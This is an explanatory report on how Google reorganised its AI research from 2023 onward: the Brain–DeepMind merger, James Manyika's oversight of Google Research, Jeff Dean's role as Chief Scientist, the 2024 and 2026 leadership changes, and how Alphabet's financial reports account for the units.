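# How Google Research came under James Manyika in 2023

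## How was Google's AI research organised before April 2023?

Until April 2023, Google had two large AI laboratories. Google Brain was part of Google Research, the company's in-house research organisation, and DeepMind was based in London. On 20 April, Google merged the two laboratories to form Google DeepMind, which now builds the company's Gemini models. The rest of Google Research was placed under James Manyika, a former management consultant who had joined Google in 2022. Jeff Dean, who had led Google Research, became Google's Chief Scientist.

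Before April 2023, Google Research, which included Brain, was part of Google, while DeepMind was a separate Alphabet company. Manyika's teams, Technology & Society, were also part of Google but did no laboratory research. Only Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, had authority over all of them.

### Google Research and the Brain team

Dean joined Google in 1999 and designed much of the machinery behind its search engine before he turned to AI. According to *Jeffrey Dean*, his page on the company's research site, he co-founded Brain in 2011 and later led both Brain and Google Research. By 2023 he led all of the company's AI and research efforts, according to Alba and Love (2023) in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. He presumably reported to Pichai, since he ran research for the entire company, but Pichai's merger announcement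 described only Dean's new reporting line.

Brain specialised in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The teams alongside it worked on quite different subjects. In *Google DeepMind*, their joint announcement of the merger, Pichai and Hassabis listed algorithms and theory, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate and sustainability, and responsible AI (research into bias, safety and other harms). Press reports often called everything Dean ran "Google Brain", which obscures the distinction Google used to divide his organisation in April 2023.

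Brain's best-known results were tools that the whole industry adopted. TensorFlow, which Dean helped design and Google released free of charge in 2015, is software for building and training neural networks. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is a network design that made it practical to learn from far more data than before. Nearly every large language model uses it, including those behind ChatGPT. Google Research also trained its own large language models. PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns, and Google trained it on 6,144 of its own TPU chips.

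### DeepMind, and why Google had two laboratories

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for a reported $625 million. Hassabis told Patel in July 2023, in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, that the founders expected to need much more computing power and that Google had the most. He said the two sides also agreed that DeepMind would pursue artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human, and would use AI to speed up science. After Google reorganised itself under Alphabet, DeepMind was a separate company outside Google, with Hassabis as chief executive. He reported to Alphabet's chief executive, who by 2023 was Pichai.

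DeepMind specialised in combining deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve its score. Games suited this approach because they generate plenty of data and have a clear winner. This work produced AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, came from the scientific half of DeepMind's remit, and Hassabis said a million researchers had used it.

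Google had two AI laboratories because it had built Brain itself and bought DeepMind, whose mission was agreed as part of the purchase. Hassabis also attributed the arrangement to Google's founders, who liked to "let many flowers bloom". He said Brain's remit was closer to Google's products, while DeepMind's was to push research forward.

The contrast was not absolute, though. DeepMind had an applied team that put its research into Google products, and Hassabis counted hundreds of launches. Unlike Alphabet's other ventures, DeepMind never had to become an independent business. Hassabis was not quite consistent about how the two cultures compared. He called them "quite different" when explaining the past, but when discussing the merger he said they were more alike than the press had reported.

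Brain and DeepMind overlapped mainly in language models. Brain had PaLM and DeepMind had Chinchilla, according to The Decoder's *How Google's Gemini AI model got its name*. DeepMind had also built a chatbot, Sparrow. Parallel projects need little hardware while models are small, but once a single training run occupies thousands of chips, two teams pursuing the same goal compete for the same hardware. Nobody below Pichai had authority over both Brain and DeepMind.

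### Manyika's post

Manyika was born in Zimbabwe and has a doctorate in AI and robotics from Oxford, but he spent nearly three decades at the consultancy McKinsey. For more than 12 of those years he led research at the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's economic research arm, on how AI and other technologies affect business, productivity and jobs. In January 2022 Google hired him as its first senior vice president of Technology and Society, reporting to Pichai. McKinsey's website profile, *James Manyika*, describes the position as newly created.

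Engadget's *Google's new senior VP will explore technology's impact on society* reports that, according to Google, Manyika would help shape the company's views on AI, the future of work and sustainability, and would focus on long-term questions. Business Chief's *Meet Google's first head of tech and society, James Manyika* adds the digital economy and computing infrastructure to the list. AI was at first only one part of the job, which De Vynck's 2023 Washington Post profile called "part ambassador and part internal strategist". Manyika presented Google's position to academics, governments and the media, and explained to Google's executives how their technology was affecting the world.

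None of this amounts to running a laboratory, and Manyika's own account is consistent with that. In Greylock's *Social Intelligence*, an interview from early 2022, he said he expected to do research, to think about the company's next investments and their effects on society, and to spend time with the AI teams of "Jeff and Demis" (Dean and Hassabis). He did have staff of his own. Pichai later referred to Manyika's "existing Tech & Society teams" but did not say how large they were.

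Manyika's public role grew with interest in AI. On 5 December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, he spoke for Google at a Fortune conference about AI's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges", as Robison (2022) reported in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating but that the search giant*. His discussions with Pichai, Dean, Hassabis and Marian Croak, the vice president for responsible AI, produced the company's slogan for AI, "bold and responsible", which Google first used in January 2023. By then he was working with the heads of both laboratories, although he ran neither.

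### How Google Labs came to Manyika

Manyika took over his first operating teams from elsewhere in Google two months before the merger, because of a resignation. In November 2021 Google had gathered long-term projects into a new division called Labs, led by Clay Bavor, who had been its head of virtual reality. 9to5Google's *Google reorg creates new 'Labs' group focused on 'high-potential, long-term projects'* lists augmented and virtual reality, the Starline video-conferencing booth and Area 120, an incubator for employees' start-up ideas. Labs also included blockchain work.

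On 8 February 2023 Bavor announced that he was leaving to found an AI company with Bret Taylor, the former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Google chose not to replace him and divided his division. Reports differ slightly on the terms:

- A Google spokesperson, Chris Pappas, told Peters, in *Google's head of VR is leaving to form an AI company*, that the Labs team would move to Technology & Society under Manyika. Much of the augmented-reality work would go to two other executives, Hiroshi Lockheimer and Rick Osterloh.
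- Bloomberg's *Salesforce's Bret Taylor to Start AI Firm With Departing Google VP* (2023) has Manyika receiving the Labs projects "dedicated to emerging technology", with augmented reality again going to Lockheimer and Osterloh.
- 9to5Google's *Google AR head Clay Bavor leaving the company after 18 years* likewise has the emerging-technology work continuing under Technology & Society.

Manyika took charge of Google Labs in February 2023, and the transfer was not a result of the April merger. He received the Labs team and its experimental projects, but not most of the augmented-reality work that had been Bavor's main business for years. Area 120 was already much smaller after Alphabet's job cuts that winter.

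### ChatGPT and the pressure for change

OpenAI, a San Francisco start-up, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hassabis told Patel that several companies, including his own, had similarly capable language models, and that public demand for a chatbot had surprised them all, OpenAI included. Google had mostly used its models to improve existing products, such as search and translation.

Accounts differ on why Google had held back. Some employees blamed worries about legal trouble and the company's reputation, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a May 2023 Washington Post article based on interviews with 11 current and former staff. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had left Google and was by then running a competitor, told the paper that Google had held back to protect its existing revenue, not out of caution.

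Google executives declared a "Code Red" in December 2022 and told staff to focus on AI. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot, Bard, and a promotional tweet showed it making a mistake. Google opened Bard to the public in March. Researchers were leaving for start-ups, some of them frustrated that Google would not make moves they thought obvious, such as putting a chatbot into search. DeepMind was also moving closer to Google. Alphabet said in February that it would stop counting the laboratory among its "Other Bets" in its accounts.

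When Patel put the sequence of events to him (ChatGPT, then Microsoft's chatbot in Bing, then the merger), Hassabis accepted it but called the link "more indirect". He said ChatGPT confirmed what researchers had felt for two or three years, that the systems were ready to leave the laboratory, and that this called for fewer, larger projects. Both explanations could be true, since Google may have had good technical reasons to combine its laboratories for years but still needed pressure from a competitor to do it.

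### Joint work on a model before the merger

Brain and DeepMind were building a language model together before Google merged them. The Decoder's *Gemini*, published while the two were still separate, summarises a report by The Information that work on Gemini, a competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4, had begun in the previous few weeks and would use tens of thousands of Google's chips. Each laboratory had wanted to build its own model, but the computing demands were so large that the two had "little choice but to work together", according to one person familiar with the situation. Dean himself was writing code for Gemini.

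That account rests on unnamed insiders, but the people who led the project have since confirmed the main point on the record. In a May 2026 conversation, transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Oriol Vinyals, who had led language-model work at DeepMind, said he believed the project started in early 2023. Dean recalled writing a half-page memo arguing that it was "silly" to split ideas and computing power between teams "that weren't really collaborating". On the Latent Space podcast three months earlier, he had remembered the memo as a page long and used the word "stupid". He hasn't published the memo, and neither conversation includes its date.

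Dean's recollection seems to conflict with what Hassabis told Patel in 2023, that the laboratories had collaborated a great deal on individual projects over the previous decade. Both may be right if the collaboration did not extend to the large models, where it would have saved the most.

Google (2024), in explaining the name Gemini, placed the merger first and described the models as the new unit's first mission. The earlier press report and Vinyals's memory both suggest that work on the models began before the merger. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told his staff on the day of the merger that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months". Most likely, the April change brought an existing project under a single management.

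### The February 2023 publication rule

Dean had long run his department like a university, the Washington Post reported, and its staff had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. At a quarterly meeting of the research division in February 2023, he told them that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading those papers, and that from then on Google would share its findings only after it had turned the work into products.

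The Post attributed these remarks to two anonymous people with knowledge of the meeting. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* repeats the finding, citing the Post, so it does not count as a second confirmation. The rule's scope is also uncertain. Dean addressed the whole division, which included people working on quantum computing and climate, but the extra approvals that employees described applied to "relevant AI research". Dean had no authority over DeepMind.

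For language-model researchers, the change further tightened rules that had already become stricter after the Code Red in December. One former researcher described repeated, intense reviews by senior staff before a paper could be published. Employees watching the February meeting online mostly approved of the change, and one told the Post that OpenAI had been "beating us at our own game". Others feared that competitors would publish their discoveries first, or that managers would use the rule to suppress awkward findings. They had in mind the precedent of a 2020 paper on the harms of large language models by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team. Google later fired both of them. Some researchers had joined Google on the promise that they could keep publishing, and a number of them left.

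## Who reported to whom after the merger, and what was Jeff Dean's new job?

The best evidence for the new reporting lines is two staff memos that Google published on 20 April 2023. In his memo, which makes up most of the joint announcement with Hassabis, Pichai set out the top roles, with Hassabis as chief executive of Google DeepMind, Dean as Chief Scientist, and Manyika in charge of Google Research. In the other memo, Hassabis named some of the people at the next level down who would lead the new unit with him. Neither memo gives every reporting line, so the table marks the ones that neither man stated.

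| Person or group | Before 20 April 2023 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brain team | Dean, within Google Research | Hassabis, within Google DeepMind |
| Rest of Google Research | Dean | Manyika |
| Jeff Dean | Pichai (presumed) | Pichai |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu, of DeepMind | Hassabis (presumed) | Hassabis (implied) |
| Zoubin Ghahramani, of Brain | Dean (presumed) | Kavukcuoglu |
| Eli Collins, vice president of product | Not stated | Hassabis |
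| Scientific Board of Google DeepMind | Did not exist | Kavukcuoglu leads it |

Manyika already reported to Pichai, and a later biography, XPRIZE's *Dr. James Manyika*, still describes him as "reporting to the CEO". Google Research therefore still had one executive between it and Pichai, as it had under Dean. Dean had built many of the systems his researchers used, while Manyika came from consulting and also ran other teams.

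Alba and Love wrote that Manyika would take over as head of Google Research. Pichai wrote only that it would report to Manyika, which allowed for someone else to run it day to day, as the computer scientist Yossi Matias has done since 2024.

Inside Google DeepMind, most of the management posts the memos mention went to DeepMind people. Hassabis ran the unit, and Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind since its early days, led its research managers. Ghahramani came from Brain and joined the research managers, who were one level below Hassabis's own team. Kavukcuoglu would also lead the new Scientific Board, which was to oversee the unit's research progress and direction.

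Brain had some say in the board. Hassabis promised representatives "from across the orgs", and he planned to settle the membership within days with Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Ghahramani and "Shane", presumably Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder. Two of those five, Dean and Ghahramani, came from Google Research. Manyika was not in this group, although Hassabis named him in the same memo as a partner in the months of preparation.

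### How Manyika's division got its name

Google DeepMind was the only new unit Pichai named on 20 April. Google Research would "report in to James Manyika along with his existing Tech & Society teams". On that wording, Manyika now had two organisations under him, and the memo did not merge them.

The combined title, "SVP, Research, Technology & Society", came later, and Google seems to have introduced it without an announcement. In mid-May Marketplace (2023) interviewed Manyika as senior vice president of technology and society, the title he had held since 2022. The radio programme may have been a few weeks out of date, but Alba and Love had also used the old title on the day of the merger. The combined title appears on a speaker page for the 2023 HLTH health conference, which also describes him as overseeing Google Research. The earliest firmly dated example is the author's note under an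 article by Manyika (2024) in Fortune, from 16 January 2024.

Manyika's title still didn't include "Labs" then, although he had taken charge of Google Labs eleven months earlier. Google's author page now lists him as "SVP, Research, Labs, Technology & Society" but doesn't date the change, so the title is a poor guide to when he took over each team. Some biographies, including ITU's *Commissioner — James Manyika*, call him president for the same four areas. The XPRIZE biography gives both ranks, with senior vice president as his grade in the company and president as his post.

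Neither biography lists Google DeepMind among the teams Manyika leads or oversees, though both describe him as focusing on its most ambitious innovations. The teams they list are Google Research, Google Labs and several smaller groups.

### What the post of Chief Scientist involved

Pichai said that Dean, as Google's Chief Scientist, would report to him and serve both Google Research and Google DeepMind. Dean would work alongside Hassabis to help set the direction of the company's AI research, and would lead its "most critical and strategic technical projects related to AI". The first was a series of multimodal models, which can handle images and sound as well as text. Pichai did not name the project, but it was almost certainly Gemini, which the two laboratories had already begun.

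Pichai called the role "elevated", but two unnamed people told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would not oversee large teams.

The published memo supports the sources on the main point. Brain went to Hassabis and the rest of Google Research went to Manyika, so every group Dean had led now had another boss, and Pichai mentioned no new team for him. The sources also said explicitly that this amounted to leaving management. Neither they nor Pichai said whether Dean had asked for the change.

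"Elevated" can be accurate too, if it refers to the scope of the job. Dean had no authority over DeepMind before, and now he had a say in research at both DeepMind and Google Research. His direct line to Pichai was probably not new. In his memo, Pichai mentioned Dean's wider remit but not the loss of his department, as one would expect from a chief executive introducing a reorganisation to staff.

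Dean gave up most of a department head's authority to decide whom to hire and promote, and to move people and computing power between projects. But he could still make technical decisions for people who reported to Hassabis on the projects Pichai had assigned to him. He could also take a disagreement with Hassabis or Manyika straight to Pichai, because he worked for neither of them. If one of them had refused to lend him researchers, he would have needed Pichai to overrule them. This is an inference from the reporting lines, as the memos contain no rules for settling such disputes.

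Dean's position was probably weaker in Google Research than in Google DeepMind. Pichai gave him a specific project for Google DeepMind to build. In Google Research he had the title and a general role in setting the direction of AI research, but no named project. Much of what remained there, such as quantum computing, was not primarily AI research.

### What Dean did as Chief Scientist

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023 with a list of the people who had built them. Google credited Dean and Oriol Vinyals equally as "overall technical leads", responsible for the technical direction of the whole effort. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu were "program leads", responsible for the organisational side. These roles fit both accounts of Dean's job from April. He led Google's most important AI project, as Pichai had promised, and other people managed it, as the unnamed sources had suggested.

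The list includes hundreds of people from Google Research, Google's cloud division and Labs, as well as Google DeepMind. Manyika is listed as an ordinary contributor, a category Google defined as people who were partially involved. Dean was therefore setting the technical direction for people in several parts of the company who had other bosses. The credits don't show who prevailed when the leads disagreed, but they are good evidence that Dean's role was more than honorary.

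Dean kept the position as the project grew. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, he introduced them as two of Gemini's three co-leads. The third co-lead was presumably Vinyals, who appeared with both of them and Kavukcuoglu in a May 2026 conversation published by The Transcript Desk.

That conversation also helps to explain why Dean could lead without a department. He had known the others for many years:

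- In 2000 he telephoned Shazeer, who was deciding whether to accept a job at Google, and talked him into it. Google then made Dean his mentor, and the two shared an office for about three and a half years.
- He made a similar call to Vinyals in about 2012. Vinyals remembered sitting at Dean's desk while Dean wrote code for one of their first joint projects.
- He met Kavukcuoglu when Google was considering whether to buy DeepMind. After a day of presentations in London, Dean asked to see the code, and Kavukcuoglu took him through it.

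These are friendly reminiscences at a company event, so they are unlikely to include any quarrels, but they show that Dean had standing with Gemini's other leaders long before he had his title. Vinyals also recalled that in Brain's early years, a team that ran out of computing capacity only had to tell Dean, who would double it by changing a number on an internal website. Dean agreed that he had once had "superuser powers", and said that exponential growth had eventually ended them. By the time of Gemini, the company's leaders had to allocate computing power on that scale.

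Dean also spoke publicly in the role. In February 2024, as Chief Scientist of both organisations, he presented the company's scientific work to the National AI Advisory Committee (Dean, 2024, *AI and Science at Google*). The committee advises the US government, and Manyika was its vice chair. Dean's slides started from a list of engineering challenges that included cheap solar energy, clean water and better medicines. In July he defended the merger to Fortune (2024), arguing against splitting ideas and computing power, much as he had in his memo. Fortune still described him as reporting directly to Pichai.

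There is much less evidence of what Dean did for Google Research. Google Cloud's *Jeff Dean*, a speaker biography, describes him as "focusing on AI advances" for both organisations but gives no examples from either. The press often left Google Research out of his title. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, for instance, calls him chief scientist of Google DeepMind. His documented work was mostly on Gemini, though he may have spent a good deal of time on Google Research without reporters noticing.

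Some employees evidently thought Dean's influence went beyond technical questions. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in June 2026 over a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Turner had spent months arguing against the contract internally and had tried to enlist Dean as an ally. She writes that the campaign "went nowhere" but does not report how Dean responded, so it is unclear whether his support would have helped.

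### The changes of August 2026

Dean held the post for a little over three years. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he was leaving Google after 27 years. He was starting a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose, with Sanjay Ghemawat, a senior engineer who had worked with him on Google's early search systems.

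Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Vinyals and Quoc Le, another Google researcher, joined as co-founders. The company keeps ties to Alphabet, which is a founding investor and will supply cloud computing. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company the team could make choices that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

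Shazeer had left for OpenAI in June, and Vinyals was leaving with Dean. If Vinyals was the third technical co-lead of Gemini, Google lost all three in about two months.

In the same announcement, Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind to become its Chair and Alphabet's Chief Scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, by then chief technology officer, took over Google DeepMind as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai, and the unit no longer has its own chief executive. He runs Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers.

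It is less clear how much this changed in practice. The Information argued that it "doesn't mean much", because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the unit day to day. Hassabis wrote in his memo that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while", which is consistent with that. One anonymous engineer also told Nolan that the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

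Three engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that the laboratory was losing its independence. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said the unit would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next major model, had already missed several release dates, but Google did not give the delays as a reason for the reshuffle. It also told Axios that the moves of Dean and Hassabis were unconnected, despite the shared date.

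Hassabis's new job differs from Dean's old one, although their titles are similar. Pichai had made Dean Chief Scientist to two named research organisations and put him in charge of technical projects. He asked Hassabis to focus on artificial general intelligence and science, and to advise Google DeepMind on its models and research.

The published memos of August 2026 mention neither Google Research nor Manyika. Google therefore announced no change to the arrangement it had made in April 2023, but it also left open who, if anyone, would replace Dean as chief scientist of Google Research. It does not appear to have named a successor by early December 2026, although it could have filled the role internally without telling the press. Hassabis may advise Google Research as Chief Scientist of Alphabet, but neither he nor Pichai mentioned that when describing his job.

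## Which research went to Google DeepMind in 2023, and which stayed with Manyika?

Pichai divided the research by subject. In the memo he published with Hassabis, he gave Google DeepMind the Brain team and the task of building what Pichai and Hassabis called Google's "most capable and responsible general AI systems". Google Research kept what he described as fundamental computer science, in six fields:

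- Algorithms and theory is the study of how to solve computing problems with as little time and memory as possible, and of which problems no program can solve quickly.
- Privacy and security covers ways to protect data and systems, such as learning from many people's records without exposing any one person's.
- Quantum computing uses the physics of very small particles to attempt calculations that would take ordinary computers far too long. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2023, its annual report to US regulators, lists the field among the "frontier technologies" in which the company was investing for the long term.
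- Health research applies AI to medicine. One project in 2023 was Med-PaLM 2, a language model that answers medical questions.
- Climate and sustainability research aims to cut emissions and to predict the effects of a warming planet. In 2023 Google extended Flood Hub, which forecasts river floods, to 80 countries.
- In responsible AI, Google released a set of example images in 2023 that teaches people to label skin tones consistently, so that developers can build products that work for more people.

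The first three fields had little to do with chatbots, and where they belonged was fairly obvious. The others were harder to separate from Google DeepMind's work. For example, AlphaFold stayed with Google DeepMind, although scientists use its protein structures to develop malaria vaccines and cancer drugs. Pichai also told Google DeepMind to build its systems "more safely and responsibly" while leaving responsible AI with Google Research. Google moved responsible AI teams a year later.

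Pichai introduced his list with "such as", so it was probably incomplete. He didn't say where speech recognition or computer vision belonged, and he didn't forbid Google Research from building its own large models.

### What Google Research presented in May 2023

Google held I/O, its annual developer conference, on 10 May 2023, less than three weeks after the merger. On 25 May, *Google Research at I/O 2023* (Manyika and Dean, 2023) described the research behind the announcements. Manyika signed it as "SVP Google Research and Technology & Society", an early version of his later combined title.

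They presented the results as the work of "the Google Research community", but much of that work fell under Google DeepMind in the April division. The table sorts the main items by subject, using Pichai's wording. Only PaLM 2 is linked to a named Google DeepMind executive, so the other placements are inferences.

| Item | What it does | Side of the April division |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | Large language model, used in more than 25 Google products and features | Google DeepMind |
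| Codey | Version of PaLM 2 that helps programmers write and fix code | Google DeepMind, probably |
| Bard, Search Generative Experience, Project Tailwind | A chatbot, AI summaries in search and an AI notebook | Neither: products built on PaLM 2 |
| MakerSuite | Lets developers try out instructions for PaLM 2 | Unclear |
| Med-PaLM 2 | Version of PaLM 2 for medical questions | Both |
| Imagen, Phenaki, MusicLM | Generate images, video and music from text | Google DeepMind, probably |
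| Chirp | Recognises speech in more than 100 languages | Unclear |
| Universal Translator | Dubs videos, preserving the speaker's voice and matching the lips | Unclear |
| Scene Semantic API | Identifies roads, buildings and other objects for augmented-reality apps | Unclear |
| Green Light | Recommends better timings for traffic lights | Google Research |
| Flood Hub | Forecasts river floods | Google Research |
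| Skin-tone examples, sign-language competition | Help developers make products that work for more people | Google Research |

PaLM 2 is the clearest mismatch. It was Google's newest general-purpose language model, and Pichai had assigned such models to Google DeepMind. Ghahramani (2023), writing as a vice president of Google DeepMind, announced it in *Introducing PaLM 2* on the day of the conference. Two weeks later, Manyika and Dean put it first in a post about Google Research. SiliconANGLE (2023) also credited the model to Google Research, but quoted Ghahramani under his new Google DeepMind title.

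Timing probably explains this. Google can't have developed PaLM 2 in the 20 days between the merger and the conference, so nearly all the work must have happened under the old structure. Ghahramani had come from Brain. Google Research could fairly claim to have developed the model even though Google DeepMind was now responsible for it.

The specialised systems are harder to place. Chirp was trained on 12 million hours of speech, but it only transcribes, so it does not fit "general AI" well. It also does not belong to any of the six fields that Pichai listed. Imagen, Phenaki and MusicLM are closer to Google DeepMind's task because they are large generative models, although each produces only one kind of output.

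MakerSuite's placement is unclear for another reason. It grew out of research into tools for controlling language models, and Manyika and Dean wrote that employees had sped up the development of PaLM 2 by using early versions. A team making such tools could have worked in either organisation, but it needed close contact with the people training the model.

Of the 17 projects and products in the post, only four were clearly in fields that Google Research had kept. None of the 17 was mainly about algorithms, privacy or quantum computing, partly because I/O showcases products and research in those fields rarely produces anything to demonstrate on stage. The post is therefore a poor guide to how Manyika's researchers spent their time, but it does show that Google's presentation of its work didn't yet reflect the April split.

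Alphabet's annual report for 2024 is better evidence that the division was incomplete in practice. In it, Alphabet wrote that it had consolidated the teams building general AI models "across Google Research and Google DeepMind" in April 2024, so Google Research must still have had such teams a year after the merger. A company has to be more careful in a regulatory filing like this one than in a blog post. The statement doesn't specify how large the teams were or which models they had built.

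### Med-PaLM 2, a project on both sides

Google Research had kept health, but Med-PaLM 2, a medical model, was the kind of model that Google DeepMind was now supposed to build. Its history shows why health research and model development were difficult to separate.

The project began with the original PaLM. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* describes how the researchers first assembled MultiMedQA, a collection of questions from medical exams, medical research and the public. They used it to test PaLM and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions. *Large language models facilitating modern molecular biology and novel drug development* reports that Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, more than 17 points above the previous best.

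Because a good exam score does not guarantee that a model will give patients sensible advice, the researchers adapted Flan-PaLM further to medicine and called the result Med-PaLM. They then had people compare how Med-PaLM and clinicians answered consumers' questions. Med-PaLM did well, though somewhat worse than the clinicians overall.

Med-PaLM 2 followed within months. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* attributes the model's improvement to a stronger underlying model, further adaptation to medicine, and better prompting. In March 2023, Google announced a score of about 85% on the exam questions, according to *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology*. By I/O the score was 86.5%, and Manyika and Dean wrote that the next step was to include X-rays.

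Under Pichai's division of research, the underlying model, PaLM 2, belonged to Google DeepMind, while the medical adaptation and testing belonged with health in Google Research. Before April 2023, Dean could settle any dispute between Brain and the health researchers. Afterwards, a health team under Manyika that wanted a better base model had to get one from Google DeepMind, under Hassabis. That would not have mattered much while the two organisations cooperated, but it made Google Research dependent on Google DeepMind for work in a field it had officially kept.

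Authors' affiliations help show who did the work, but they are weak evidence about the new structure. The review that reports Flan-PaLM's score credits MultiMedQA to "Google and DeepMind", which suggests that people from both were involved before the merger. Google announced the first Med-PaLM 2 results in March and merged the laboratories in April, and Karan Singhal and colleagues published the paper in May. A Brain researcher on the project could correctly have given Google Research as an affiliation, because the work took place there, even if they were already working for Google DeepMind when the paper appeared.

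Even an up-to-date affiliation would only identify an author's employer or department. Which organisation controlled the work depends on who proposed the project, whose budget paid for the chips, and who could decide to release the model to hospitals.

### How Alphabet accounts for the two organisations

Alphabet's accounts follow a different division, based on which part of the company bears the cost. They have three segments: Google Services, which includes search, advertising, YouTube and Android; Google Cloud, which sells computing and software to businesses; and Other Bets, which contains the companies outside Google. Costs that Alphabet does not charge to any segment go into a separate line called Alphabet-level activities, formerly "corporate costs, unallocated" (Alphabet, 2024).

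Before 2023 DeepMind was in Other Bets and the Brain team was in Google Services. Alphabet changed this in two steps:

1. From the first quarter of 2023, before the merger, it moved DeepMind to Alphabet-level activities. Alphabet gave the reason as DeepMind's growing collaboration with all three segments, and it restated earlier years to match.
2. From the second quarter it reported the whole of Google DeepMind there, including Brain. It did not restate earlier periods this time, so Brain's costs up to March 2023 remain in Google Services.

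The rest of Google Research apparently stayed in Google Services. Alphabet announced no move for it in 2023, and a year later described the model-building teams as having been "under Google Research in our Google Services segment". Alphabet began reporting those teams' costs under Alphabet-level activities in the second quarter of 2024, again without restating earlier results.

This treatment fits the purpose of the merger. Google DeepMind's models were meant for the entire company, so charging their costs to one segment would have made that segment look less profitable than it was. But it leaves no separate figure for Google Research, whose costs are included in the $176.7 billion that Google Services spent in 2023, mostly on things other than research.

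The line that contains Google DeepMind has grown quickly. The table uses the annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Reported loss | Currency-hedging gain or loss | Loss without hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,085 | 149 gain | 3,234 |
| 2022 | 1,299 | 1,960 gain | 3,259 |
| 2023 | 9,186 | 236 gain | 9,422 |
| 2024 | 10,541 | 211 gain | 10,752 |
| 2025 | 16,760 | 127 loss | 16,633 |

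None of these amounts is Google DeepMind's budget. Alphabet-level activities also include philanthropy, some finance, personnel and legal costs, and certain fines and settlements. The hedging column comes from contracts that protect Alphabet's revenue against exchange-rate changes and are unrelated to AI. The segment results add up to Alphabet's total only if the reported loss already includes the hedging amounts.

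The $7.9 billion rise in the reported loss in 2023, the year of the merger, is an especially misleading measure of growth in AI spending. A large hedging gain had reduced the 2022 loss, and 2023 included about $3.9 billion for job cuts and office closures across the company. Without these items, the loss rose from about $3.3 billion to about $5.5 billion. The second figure is approximate because Alphabet put most, though not quite all, of the job-cut and office charges in this line.

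The remaining increase of roughly $2.2 billion probably includes nine months of the Brain team's costs and the cost of developing Gemini. It can't come from moving DeepMind out of Other Bets, because the restated 2022 figure already includes DeepMind. The accounts don't show how much of the increase is due to Brain and how much to new spending.

By 2025 AI was clearly the main component. Alphabet wrote that the line "primarily" reflected shared AI research and development, including staff pay and the use of computing equipment to develop general AI models. The $16.8 billion for that year includes costs from outside Google DeepMind and omits some of Google DeepMind's own. The team behind the Gemini app joined Google DeepMind in October 2024, but Alphabet continued to report its costs in Google Services. The figure is therefore not even an upper limit on what Google DeepMind cost in 2025.

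### DeepMind's British company

DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company behind the original DeepMind laboratory, remained a separate legal company after the merger and still files its own accounts. In the *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, its directors described the merger as an "internal alignment of priorities" that "had no impact on the operations of the company".

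Pichai had presented the change as a new era for Google's AI, but the directors were describing only the company's business, which is to provide research and development to other parts of Alphabet that pay for it. The company did this both before and after the merger. The directors' statement is good evidence that the legal entity carried on as before, but it doesn't show whether researchers kept the same projects or managers.

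The company's income from the rest of Alphabet fell from £1,527 million in 2023 to £1,325 million in 2024. Its profit still rose from £113 million to £174 million, because its administrative expenses fell by £277 million, mainly because other Alphabet companies charged it less. These amounts depend on how Alphabet's companies bill one another, so the fall in income does not mean that Google DeepMind was shrinking. Google was moving more teams into it in 2024.

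The British accounts can't be used to count Google DeepMind's staff either, because everyone who works for DeepMind Technologies Limited is an employee of another Alphabet company.

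## How was the division of work redrawn after 2023, and where does it stand now?

Google revised the April 2023 division of work a year later. On 18 April 2024, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving the Google Research teams that still built AI models to Google DeepMind, along with the Responsible AI teams. Two other groups would join a new division for devices and Android. Google Research kept its remaining teams, with a narrower remit and a new leader under Manyika.

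### The April 2024 memo

| Teams in Google Research | Where they went | Pichai's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that focus on building models | Google DeepMind | To do the work that needs most computing power in one place, and give product teams a single source of models |
| Responsible AI teams | Google DeepMind | To be closer to the people building the models |
| Computational photography and on-device intelligence | Platforms & Devices | To bring AI expertise to Google's devices and software |
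| Everything else | Stayed in Google Research | To give it a "clear and distinct mandate" |

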